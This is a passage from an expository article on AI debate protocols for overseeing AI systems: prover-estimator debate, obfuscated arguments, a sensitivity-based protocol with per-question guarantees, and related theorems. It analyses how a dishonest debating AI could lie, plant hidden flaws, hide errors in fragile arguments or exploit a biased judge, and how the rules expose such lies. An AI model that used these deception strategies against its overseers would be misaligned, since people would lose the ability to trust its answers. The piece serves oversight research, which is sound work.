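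Suppose a claim is true if most of 60 studies support it, and 40 of them do. At least 10 of those 40 must be wrong to overturn the claim. If 10 of the 40, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the claim is certain to fail. No other pattern of errors makes the claim more likely to fail at the same error rate, so ρ is 4. For a conjunctive argument with 1,024 subclaims, ρ is 1,024, because one randomly placed error is enough to make the argument fail.

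The first version of the definition was stricter. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave an example in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should produce about 95% confidence in the claim. Barnes observed that this version required a claim's error to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which excluded every conjunctive argument, where all the subclaims must be true. The later version lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each step, but a large ρ makes the rewards very small.

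### Why the stakes grow

Under the later rules, each stake is ρ times the one before it, and the last is 1. Suppose ρ is 4, Alice splits claims three times, and Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0%. In each round, he can admit the truth, which conflicts with his previous estimate, or he can keep his estimates consistent by lying about the subclaims too. Stability limits how small these new lies can be, so to hide an error of 1 he needs an error of at least 1/4 on some subclaim. Alice picks the subclaim where he is most wrong.

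| Stage | Stake | Bob's smallest error on the current claim | What he loses if he stops lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Judge's ruling | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |

The debater's error can shrink by a factor of four in each round, but the stake grows by the same factor, so he can delay the loss without reducing it. At the end, the judge gives the correct answer even if the debater never does.

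If Bob had told the truth from the start, Alice would have received the opening reward of 1/256. By lying, he avoids losing that amount but loses 1/64, which is four times as much. The proof of completeness generalizes this calculation.

The calculation fails for a true claim with 1,024 subclaims that must all hold. If Alice splits the claim once and the stakes assume ρ is 4, Alice's opening reward is 1/16. Bob saves 1/16 by lying and loses only 1/1,024 when the judge rules. If the stakes assumed a ρ of 1,024, honesty would be Bob's best choice again, but Alice's opening reward would fall to about 1/1,000,000.

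### What the theorem guarantees

An honest Alice must have a stable argument and be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly. Irving stressed the second condition because algebra offers ways to rewrite a problem so that plenty of independent evidence supports its answer. An argument rewritten this way would be stable but useless to Alice, because she wouldn't know whether its parts were true.

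The main theorem concerns Alice's average score when she splits claims *d* times:

- **Completeness:** if Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims, she can score at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy that Alice might use, Bob has a response that keeps her average score to at most *P*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η. Here *P* is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can make smaller by doing more work.

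With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, an honest Alice can score 1/4,096. If she answers only 70% of questions correctly, a well-chosen Bob limits her to about 0.7/4,096. These scores are tiny, but a blind search would give much less to learn from. If each claim had 60 subclaims and Bob picked one at random five times, developers might have to run 60<sup>5</sup>, or about 778 million, debates before he caught a single hidden flaw. With ρ = 4, a useful training signal requires on the order of 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 debates.

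Soundness does not depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing from presenting an unstable argument. If she has no stable arguments for true answers either, her average score stays low, and developers can see that training has failed. A high score shows that Alice is usually right, but only if Bob is playing well, since she can also score highly against a badly trained Bob.

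The researchers then use the theorem to predict where training should end up, which they describe as a Stackelberg equilibrium. Alice commits to a strategy first, choosing the one that will give her the highest score once Bob has made his best response to it.

In any such equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with a probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small number that sets the permitted error. With ε = 1%, she is right on more than 95% of questions. The factor of 5 comes from adding small losses, measured as fractions of the honest score:

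- Up to 2ε is lost on questions for which Alice lacks a stable argument or can't answer every subclaim.
- Another ε covers the imperfections in Bob's estimates.
- The last 2ε allows each debater to play slightly below their best.

The first of these allowances lets each condition fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> of questions, which is about one in 400,000 when ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and *d* = 5. The limit is so tight because an honest Alice normally earns 1/4,096 of a point, while a mistake in the last round can lower her score by nearly a full point.

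### Does this solve the original problem?

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce obfuscated arguments. She also didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether these arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts.

One view is that obfuscation is a problem of completeness rather than soundness. Prover-estimator debate removes a dishonest prover's reward for an obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaves, but it gives hardly any reward for a true argument with the same structure.

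Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, thought that most people who knew about the problem should change their minds more than this. Many had believed that obfuscation let liars win, and the theorem shows that the rules can prevent this. He and Barnes seem to have disagreed mainly about what people had believed before, since both accepted that true but fragile arguments remain unprotected.

Barnes suggested that a better protocol might detect whether the debaters would know where to look for a mistake if the argument contained one. In the proof that a primality test works, they would know which part to examine, because they have mathematical concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct. They would not know this in the argument that divides possible factors into intervals. Such a protocol could accept some long, fragile arguments and reject obfuscated ones. It still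 wouldn't help with things that an AI knows but can't support with any argument that people understand.

### How Bob's estimates can match Alice's knowledge

Symmetry makes Bob's task easy in the example with four subclaims, but in general Alice may know something about where the mistake is. She might know that it is probably in the second half, or that certain kinds of subclaim are usually false. Bob's estimates have to account for everything she could use against him.

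The proof relies on a concept close to one in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a paper about what makes predictions good. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A tester sees the forecast and either the actual weather or a random draw with a 30% chance of "rain", and has to work out which it is. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no tester from a chosen group can do this much better than chance over many days.

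Formally, let *i* be the case, *o*\* what actually happened, *õ* an outcome drawn from the forecast *p̃*, and *A* a tester who answers 0 or 1. The condition is:

|Pr[*A*(*i*, *o*\*; *p̃*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*i*, *õ*; *p̃*) = 1]| ≤ ε

In the debate, the testers are procedures that use Alice's own strategy. When she says an estimate is too low, she is betting that the truth is "yes" more often than Bob's probability implies. If no such test can distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth, she can't profit from these bets on average, which leaves only the opening reward. That reward depends on how often she is right, because random draws from Bob's estimates match her answers about as often as the truth does.

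To show that such estimates exist, the proof builds them by online gradient descent, a method that corrects a guess in small steps as new errors appear:

1. Bob begins by giving every combination of answers the same probability. With four subclaims there are 16 combinations, so each gets 1/16.
2. The procedure looks for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that can tell Bob's estimates from the truth.
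3. If it finds one, it shifts Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that makes the test less successful.
4. It repeats the last two steps until every test fails.

Suppose Bob gives each of 1,000 subclaims a 50% chance of being true. Alice says that 400 of these estimates are too low, and 280 of those 400 subclaims turn out to be true, so she gains an average of 0.2 per bet. Bob can run Alice's strategy himself to find out which 400 she would choose, then raise his estimates for them to 70%. Her bets on them then earn nothing on average. She may respond to the new estimates with different bets, so Bob may need to make further corrections, but the maximum number of corrections is proportional to 2<sup>*q*</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims and δ is the permitted error.

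### Could anyone build this Bob?

Nobody can carry out the procedure in the proof, because each correction compares Bob's estimates with the correct answers to the subclaims, and finding those answers could take exponentially long. The finished Bob doesn't need the answers, because he only applies the corrections. The theorem therefore proves that a good Bob exists, but developers still have to find him by ordinary training.

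The limit on Bob's size is also very high. The theorem allows him a number of operations proportional to

*q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup> × *n* × *d*<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>

where *n* is the length of the question and each operation may consult Alice's strategy. Complexity theorists can treat the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> as a constant if the number of subclaims per round stays fixed as questions get longer. This is the sense in which Brown-Cohen and Irving say that an honest debater needs computing power comparable to the opponent's. The constant can still be enormous:

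| Subclaims per round | 2<sup>3*q*</sup> |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 |
| 10 | about 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 60 | about 10<sup>54</sup> |
| 12,800 | more than 10<sup>11,500</sup> |

The last row comes from the researchers' own method for making arguments stable. They proved that a stable version of an argument exists if enough independent evidence supports the statements at its leaves. Their construction follows John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which repeats each step and takes majority votes. This requires a number of subclaims per round proportional to *c* × (8/ε)<sup>*c*</sup>, where ε is the error the argument has to tolerate and the full argument's length grows like *n*<sup>*c*</sup>. For ε = 0.1 and *c* = 2, this is 2 × 80<sup>2</sup> = 12,800, before constant factors.

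Greater precision also raises the limit. In the earlier example with ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, η has to be about 1/400,000, so dividing by η<sup>2</sup> multiplies the limit by more than 10<sup>11</sup>.

These figures are upper limits from one method of proof, and a real Bob may need far less. The factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> appears because Bob, in the proof, stores a probability for every combination of answers. For 60 studies, that is 2<sup>60</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>18</sup>. A person who believed that a quarter of the favourable studies were flawed could say so in one sentence, and a language model could estimate probabilities by answering the same question several times and counting its answers. The researchers don't know whether a much smaller Bob is always possible. Pfau asked Barnes whether her doubts came from this difference between a strategy that is efficient in theory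 and one that is usable, but her main concern was completeness.

### What if Alice knows more than Bob?

Spreading his doubt evenly protects Bob only if Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either. Suppose she planted it in the third of her four subclaims. Bob doesn't know this, so he gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks the third, says that 75% is too high, and gains 3/4 when the judge rejects it. Under stakes set for ρ = 4 and a single split, an honest Alice could expect to gain only 1/16 against an honest Bob, so she would gain 12 times as much by planting a mistake.

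A commenter called Gurkenglas asked Brown-Cohen and Irving about this case. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two debaters can use the same heuristics, as copies of one model could. He wrote that any protocol of this kind needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant". If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that she can navigate but Bob can't.

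In the theorem, Bob gets this knowledge by consulting Alice's strategy. Before answering, he can work out what she would do if he gave all four subclaims 75%. She would pick the third and say the estimate is too high, so he knows to lower it. For real AI systems, Irving proposed letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or the information she was given, and keeping the two models similar enough that Bob can use what he sees. Irving thought Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob then, but the theorem doesn't prove that showing one language model another's reasoning is enough.

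Chen and colleagues object that two debating AIs may not have equal abilities. This objection matters more here than in doubly-efficient debate because Alice never writes out most of the argument. Bob can't redo her work, so he is protected by knowing whatever she knows about it.

### A judge with a bias

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if people systematically misjudge certain kinds of statement. Suppose a judge tends to reject anything that sounds gloomy. Alice chooses how to word her subclaims, so she can break a cheerful claim that the judge would accept into true but gloomy subclaims that the judge would reject.

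If Bob gives every statement its true probability, the judge rules against him at the end. If he predicts what the judge will say, his low estimates for the subclaims conflict with his high estimate for the claim, and Alice gains from the conflict. Steiner concluded that Alice could probably win either way.

Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He suggested thinking of debate as a faster way to evaluate a very large computation that uses human judgements. For this to be safe, the computation must give acceptable results even when slightly disturbed, and training must lead to one of those results. Biased judgements can violate the first requirement before the debate begins, since evaluating every branch would also give the wrong answer. He thought a protocol might withstand some kinds of systematic error, but prover-estimator debate has no such protection.

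### Right on average

Soundness also holds only on average over a collection of questions. In the example with 400 subclaims, 280 are true and 120 are false, and Bob gives each one a 70% chance of being true. That matches the share of subclaims that are true, but it is far from the truth for any single subclaim. In a particular debate, a dishonest Alice may pick a subclaim where his estimate is wrong in the direction she names and win points for a false answer.

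The equilibrium result limits how many questions Alice gets wrong but not which ones. This matters most for rare questions with serious consequences. Suppose one training question in 10,000 asks whether a drug is safe for people with an unusual condition. Alice could get all of these wrong and still be right on 99.99% of questions, far above the 95% that the result guarantees when ε is 1%.

Bob also has to adapt whenever Alice changes her strategy, because the corrections that protect him against one strategy may leave gaps that another could exploit. This suggests updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. Even then, the agents may never reach the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that agents they trained settled into degenerate strategies instead.

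Li and colleagues consider both features serious limitations. They say that having a winning response to each of Alice's strategies is a much weaker guarantee than having a single honest strategy that works against all of them, and they expect training towards a single strategy to be more stable.

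## Can honesty be the best strategy on every single question?

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an analysis of debate could only give guarantees that hold on average. In October, four of the same researchers published a protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. Li and colleagues proved that, under this protocol, Bob can expose a false answer to any particular question without knowing anything about Alice's strategy.

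The new protocol builds on a correction to prover-estimator debate. The first proof for that protocol wrongly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead. The corrected definition is equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists had already studied. Calculating this quantity also shows Bob where to look for a lie.

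### The rules

The rules fix a sensitivity limit ρ, a number of rounds *d*, and a way of combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of its subclaims are true". The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. She loses if these answers don't add up to her claim.
3. Bob calculates how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the claim. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
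4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After *d* splits, the judge settles the last subclaim, and Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

People must also be able to easily confirm that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct answer to the claim. Alice loses if they can't confirm her proposed split, even if it is valid.

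Bob only has to understand how the subclaims combine. He doesn't have to find the false subclaim or estimate each subclaim's probability, as he did in the earlier protocols.

### Two thirds of the papers

Li and colleagues return to their example of an AI doing a social science project. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept her claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them do.

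If Alice's claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking one she lied about. With ten such picks, he would find a lie about 95% of the time. He can ignore the 33 papers that she says don't support her, because lying about those would only weaken her case.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single lie can turn a minority into a majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it only 2% of the time. Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find the lie. Instead, the rules let him win by pointing out that Alice's conclusion depends on every one of them.

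### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Fractional block sensitivity measures this difference. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse her conclusion. Suppose a claim is true if most of its three subclaims are true, and Alice says that all three are. Reversing one answer still leaves a majority, but reversing two or more reverses her conclusion, so the sensitive blocks are the three pairs and the full set of three.

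To calculate the sensitivity, one gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> and makes the total weight as large as possible. The only restriction is that the blocks containing any one subclaim may not weigh more than 1 together:

maximise Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, where every *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim *i*, Σ<sub>*B* containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1

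In the example, each pair can have a weight of 1/2. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so the weights on it add up to 1, and the total across all pairs is 3/2. The word "fractional" refers to weights like these. With whole-number weights, only one pair could have a weight of 1, because any two pairs share a subclaim.

A calculation of this type is a linear program, and every linear program has a companion called its dual. Here the dual gives a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> to each subclaim instead of each block:

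minimise Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, where every *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block *B*, Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1

Giving each of the three subclaims a weight of 1/2 satisfies this, since every pair then weighs 1. The total is again 3/2. The two programs always have the same optimum. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first as packing blocks and the second as hitting every block.

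Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its dual weight. If Alice's claim is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the claim. That block weighs at least 1, and all the subclaims together weigh at most ρ, so Bob's chance of picking one of her wrong answers is at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, the best weight is 1/17 each, which makes the sensitivity 66/17, or about 3.9. For the 50 papers, the sensitivity is 50.

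The weights can differ. Suppose the claim about the statistical assumption also requires the list of 99 papers to be complete. Then a single lie about the list could make a false claim look true. The best weights are 1 for the list and 1/17 for each of the 66 papers, and the sensitivity rises only to about 4.9. Bob asks about the list 20.5% of the time and about each of the 66 papers 1.2% of the time. Wherever Alice has lied, he has at least a 20.5% chance of picking a lie. If he were equally likely to pick any of the 100 subclaims, he would catch a lie about the list only 1% of the time.

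Sensitivity also depends on what Alice says. If a claim is true only when 1,024 subclaims are all true, its sensitivity is 1,024 only if she says that they are all true. If she says that the claim is false because the seventh subclaim is false, the sensitivity is 1, and Bob always picks the seventh. A debater who knows where the flaw is can therefore refute a long argument while keeping the sensitivity low.

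These ideas are older than AI debate. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces the definition of fractional block sensitivity to work from 2013 and 2016. Even earlier, Scott Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* studied a verifier that has a list of expected answers, checks some at random, and rejects the list if it finds a disagreement. Bob does much the same with Alice's answers.

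### How many debates does it take?

If Alice's first answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of moving from a false claim to another false claim. After *d* rounds, the judge therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this is 1 in 64. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 leaves.

A liar would usually survive one debate with these odds, so the debaters have to repeat it. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, which means that a single loss is enough to reject her answer. The sensitivity limit has a large effect on the number of repetitions in a debate with three rounds:

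| Sensitivity limit ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | at least 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 10 | at least 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |

Li and colleagues say the number of debates needed is proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup> log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. They include the logarithm because they want the chance of missing a lie to shrink as questions get longer. For *n* = 1,000, ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, about 442 debates would reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000.

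The reduction in checks increases with the size of the problem. Suppose the tree gains one level each time *n* grows tenfold, so it has three levels when *n* is 1,000. Searching a tree with 99 subclaims per claim takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> checks, while ρ<sup>*d*</sup> with ρ = 4 is about *n*<sup>0.6</sup>.

Alice can't avoid the sensitivity limit by splitting her argument more finely. Suppose she has an obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaves that must all be true. She could present it in ten rounds with two subclaims each, so that each split has a sensitivity of only 2. But sensitivities multiply from round to round, so the whole argument would still have a sensitivity of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. If the rules allow only three rounds, at least one of her splits needs 11 or more subclaims that must all hold. That exceeds the limit of 4, so Bob objects and wins. He would also win against a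 true argument with this structure.

### Protection against any liar

In prover-estimator debate, Alice could give wrong answers about a rare medical condition and still do well on average across all questions. But Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to each question separately. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, running 191 debates on one drug safety question gives at least a 95% chance of exposing a false answer to it, even if Alice answers every other question honestly.

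Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol also protects Bob when Alice knows more than he does. She may know exactly which of her 66 papers are lies, but she has to give all her answers before Bob makes his draw. As long as she can't predict the draw, she can't steer him away from the lies, however much computing power she has.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that neither could do better with another strategy, whatever the other does. Bob can follow the same instructions against every Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate he has to adapt to her strategy. If he knew which paper was a lie, he could win sooner by picking it, but even without knowing, he wins almost every time over enough debates.

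Honesty is Alice's best strategy only if the true answer has an argument within the sensitivity limit and she can answer every subclaim in it. Otherwise, an honest Alice loses as soon as Bob checks her argument. If she defends a false answer and invents 66 supporting papers, she might lose only one debate in 64. Training on single debates would then reward the lie. Repeating the debates removes nearly all of this reward, but it still doesn't make honesty the best strategy.

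Requiring Alice to answer every subclaim correctly is strict. Suppose 66 papers appear to support a true claim, but she has honestly misread two of them. Ten random picks would find at least one of her mistakes about 26% of the time, even though her conclusion is correct. One remedy is to count her losses instead of rejecting her after the first. She would lose about 3% of the picks with two misread papers, but at least 26% if her conclusion were false.

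In deeper debates, it is harder to distinguish the judge's mistakes from a debater's lies. The theorem treats whatever the judge says about a leaf as the truth. If the judge got 1% of leaves wrong at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 debates about 85% of the time. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, a liar might lose only about 2.5% of debates with this judge. It would take roughly 800 debates to reliably distinguish that rate from an honest debater's 1%.

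### What would it take to do better?

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. The limit on what 20 checks can reveal about a 1,024-leaf argument is one case of their general theorem. Suppose every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and Bob and the judge together can ask the human-judgement oracle at most *m* questions. Then at least one way of reversing the truth of the conclusion changes their chance of accepting it by at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

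The proof begins with an argument whose conclusion is true. Bob and the judge can ask only *m* questions about its leaves. The weights from the first linear program define a way to draw a sensitive block at random so that each leaf has at most a 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> chance of being in it. Their questions therefore hit the random block at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> times on average, so there is at least one block that they have at most that chance of hitting. Suppose people would give the opposite answers on exactly that block. The conclusion would be false, but Bob and the judge would see no difference unless one of their questions hit the block. Talking to Alice doesn't help, because she can behave the same way in both cases.

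To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, they need at least 0.9 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this is 58 questions, while the protocol uses 191 debates with one question each. The limit assumes all the leaves are different questions, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

The theorem limits the total work of Bob and the judge, and the judge's share can be much smaller. With doubly-efficient debate, the judge would need to settle only one leaf, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

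The theorem also treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what someone would say about a question is to ask. The proof can therefore use hypothetical people who give any combination of answers, but real people are more predictable. For example, someone who accepts one paper will probably accept another that uses the same data and method. A protocol that could rely on such patterns might need fewer questions. Li and colleagues point out that all earlier theoretical work on debate also makes the black-box assumption, and conclude that further progress requires relaxing it.

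The most powerful known way to do this is the method behind the older theorem in which a judge questions a single AI. It rewrites a computation as a polynomial, an expression built from additions and multiplications, and tests the polynomial at random numbers. A person can judge whether a study is sound and write the answer as 1 for yes or 0 for no. But the method also requires answers at values such as 7, where the question has no meaning. Extending human judgement to those values would require something like its source code, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

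They also mention a less drastic possibility. Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, and a protocol might use this to exploit the limits on her computing power. This resembles Barnes's suggestion of testing whether the debaters would know where to look for a mistake, but nobody has turned it into a working protocol.

### Could one AI do this without an opponent?

Bob needs no knowledge of the subject in this protocol. He solves a linear program and draws a random number, so an ordinary computer program could replace him if the rule for combining subclaims is simple. For a majority vote, he can find the weights by symmetry. For a complicated rule with 99 subclaims, he could have to consider nearly 2<sup>99</sup> sensitive blocks, and the calculation might be infeasible. Li and colleagues assume the rule is simple.

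*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows more generally that if the honest opponent in a debate needs only modest computing power, one can convert the debate into a protocol with a single AI and the same guarantees. This weakens the objection of Chen and colleagues that debate requires two AIs with equal abilities.

Chen and colleagues' protocol for a single AI needs a robust computation. Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight. If more than 1,000 of 100,000 human answers would have to be wrong to change the result, the sensitivity is at most 100.

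The claim about the 99 papers and the completeness of the list doesn't fit this special case, because one wrong answer in 100 can overturn it. The claim's sensitivity is still below 5, since Bob can check the list more often than any single paper. But Chen and colleagues allow any computation that meets their condition, while Li and colleagues require a tree with one agreed rule for combining subclaims. Chen and colleagues also require a complete description of the computation before it starts, and the AI has to carry out the whole computation. Li and colleagues let Alice invent her subclaims during the debate, and she never has to write out most of the tree. So neither result includes the other.

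Chen and colleagues also present a second protocol, which needs just one question to the oracle even if the computation is fragile. This gain depends on assuming that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, meaning one without very high powers. The AI first commits to two polynomials, one encoding all the questions it asked the oracle and the other encoding the answers. The verifier then chooses a random number, asks the AI for the value of both polynomials at that number, and puts the resulting question to the oracle.

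If the AI has falsified even one answer, its second polynomial differs from the correct one. Two different polynomials can agree at no more points than their degree. If the degree is at most a million and the verifier chooses among 2<sup>128</sup> numbers, the AI's chance of escaping detection is at most about 3 in 10<sup>33</sup>. The guarantee covers only AIs with realistic computing power, because an AI that could break the underlying cryptography could change its polynomials later.

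One can convert any database into an oracle of this kind, so the protocol could check work based on a fixed copy of the web. The protocol doesn't work with human judges, because the random number will almost never correspond to a question a person could understand. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to predict.

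## Which true conclusions have arguments sturdy enough to pass?

Prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity-based protocol both stop liars by rejecting fragile arguments, so an honest debater who has only a fragile argument for a true conclusion also loses. How serious this problem is depends on how often debaters can find sturdy arguments for true conclusions. Nobody has measured how often they can, but the structure of an argument gives a fair idea of whether it will pass.

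### Ten steps and nine supports

Suppose a judge is certain of every subclaim in two arguments, then lowers the probability of each to 95%. One argument has ten steps that must all hold. If mistakes are independent, the chance that they do is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. The other argument has nine separate supports, and its conclusion stands as long as most of them hold. It fails only if at least five are wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in 30,000.

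Both protocols also have to allow for mistakes that occur together, because a liar chooses what to lie about. Imagine 100 cases in which each subclaim is wrong five times. The nine supports then contain 45 mistakes in total. If these come in groups of five, the majority is wrong in 9 cases. The ten steps contain 50 mistakes, and if each falls in a different case, the argument fails in 50 cases. Dividing these worst failure rates by the 5% error rate gives the fractional block sensitivity of each argument:

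| Argument | Failures if mistakes are independent | Failures in the worst arrangement | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps that must all hold | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Majority of nine supports | 0.003% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Ten steps, each with nine supports | 0.03% | 90% | 18 |

In the last row, adding nine supports to every step almost eliminates the effect of careless mistakes, yet the sensitivity goes up. A liar needs only one false step and can misstate the supports for that step alone. With a sensitivity limit of 4, the protocol of Li and colleagues would reject this argument at the first split. For an argument to pass, its supports have to bear on the conclusion itself, or on a few steps at most.

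Most mathematical proofs are conjunctive arguments, since one wrong lemma can ruin a proof even if the theorem is true. Long chains of cause and effect are also conjunctive. Suppose an AI recommends releasing sterile insects to rid a valley of a crop pest. For the plan to work, the released insects must survive, they must mate with the wild ones, the wild population must shrink, no other pest can take its place, and the harvest must recover. If each step is 90% likely, the plan has a 59% chance of working.

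The same conclusion can have a much sturdier argument. If farmers in nine similar valleys have already released the insects, Alice can cite their results instead of relying on the chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that she needs only one stable argument, however many fragile ones exist. They expect stable arguments to be common where people weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and law. But if nobody has tried the plan before, the chain may be Alice's only argument.

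Legal cases often combine the two structures. To convict someone of theft, a court may have to find that the person took an object, that it belonged to somebody else and that the person meant to keep it. All three findings must hold, but three is within a limit of 4, and several witnesses or documents can support each one. A claim that something is absent is harder to defend. Tests can give Alice many separate reasons to think that a program does what its users want, but her claim that none of its 10,000 functions has a security hole is false if even one of them does.

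Fragile arguments can still succeed outside these two protocols if they are short enough to write out, because doubly-efficient debate lets Bob check every line. For longer arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the optimistic possibility that all the questions that matter either depend on every detail, as proofs do, or rest on noisy evidence, as most science does. Debaters could then give computer-checked proofs of the mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The mathematical half of this approach looks realistic now that AIs write Lean proofs millions of lines long. The approach does not help with the untested plan in the valley, because that plan depends on every step but has no formal proof.

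### How independent evidence makes an argument sturdy

In the first version of the prover-estimator paper, from 2025, von Neumann's majority voting makes an argument stable if the problem is *s*-supported for a large enough *s*. A problem is *s*-supported if each basic statement in the argument has *s* independent pieces of evidence that people can judge.

Suppose an argument has 100 basic statements, arranged in ten groups of ten, and all of them must be true. If each statement rests on one piece of evidence that is 95% reliable, the chance that all 100 pieces are right is 0.6%. The construction adds votes at each level:

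1. For each basic statement, Alice collects nine independent pieces of evidence and takes the majority. The error falls from 5% to about 0.003%.
2. She combines ten statements into a group. The error rises to about 0.03%, because any of the ten could be wrong.
3. She repeats the first two steps nine times for each group, with new evidence each time, and takes the majority of the nine results. The error falls to about 5 in 10<sup>16</sup>.
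4. She combines the ten groups. The error for the whole argument is about 5 in 10<sup>15</sup>.

Each vote removes more error than the next combination adds, which keeps errors from accumulating from level to level. This takes a lot of evidence. Two levels need 9 × 9 = 81 independent pieces for every basic statement, and three levels need 729. In general, *s* is the number of votes raised to the power of the number of levels. Weaker evidence needs larger votes, because if each piece is only 70% reliable, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time, and ten such statements are all right only 35% of the time.

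This result used the original definition of stability, which limited the chance of each error regardless of which other errors had occurred. Errors then behave almost independently, so voting works. The corrected definition allows errors to occur together, as in the last column of the table, and voting under each step then doesn't make a long chain less sensitive. The construction therefore shows how evidence can protect a long argument from scattered mistakes, but the argument still doesn't pass the corrected test.

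Chen and colleagues suggest similarly using repetition to make computations robust, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This guards against slips but does not make a ten-step chain easier to spot-check. A liar can overturn the chain by falsifying one answer in ten (10%) when each step has one answer, but only five in 90 (5.6%) when each step has nine.

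### Who checks that the evidence is independent?

Suppose the pest disappeared from all nine valleys because of a drought. Alice truthfully reports that it disappeared in each valley after the insects were released, and people accept the rule that the insects work if the pest disappeared in most valleys. Bob can pick any valley, but the judge will confirm what Alice said about it, so she wins every debate even though her conclusion that the insects work is false.

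Neither protocol catches this mistake, because the soundness proofs assume that correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim, and here they don't. If Alice's argument for a true conclusion is unstable, she loses and the judge misses a truth. Wrongly assuming that her evidence is independent is more dangerous, because it leads the judge to accept a falsehood.

A small shared risk can make a majority of nine supports much less reliable. If the supports are independent and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about once in 30,000 times. If there is also a 1% chance that a common cause makes all nine wrong together, the majority is wrong about once in 100 times.

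One could make Alice state, as a tenth subclaim, that no common cause explains the results. An error in that subclaim alone would undermine the conclusion, so the sensitivity would rise from 1.8 to 2.8, still below 4. Bob would question the tenth subclaim 36% of the time. But to defend it, Alice would have to rule out drought, disease, a new pesticide, a change of crops and anything else that might have affected all nine valleys. She would have to be right about every one, so the argument for independence may itself be fragile.

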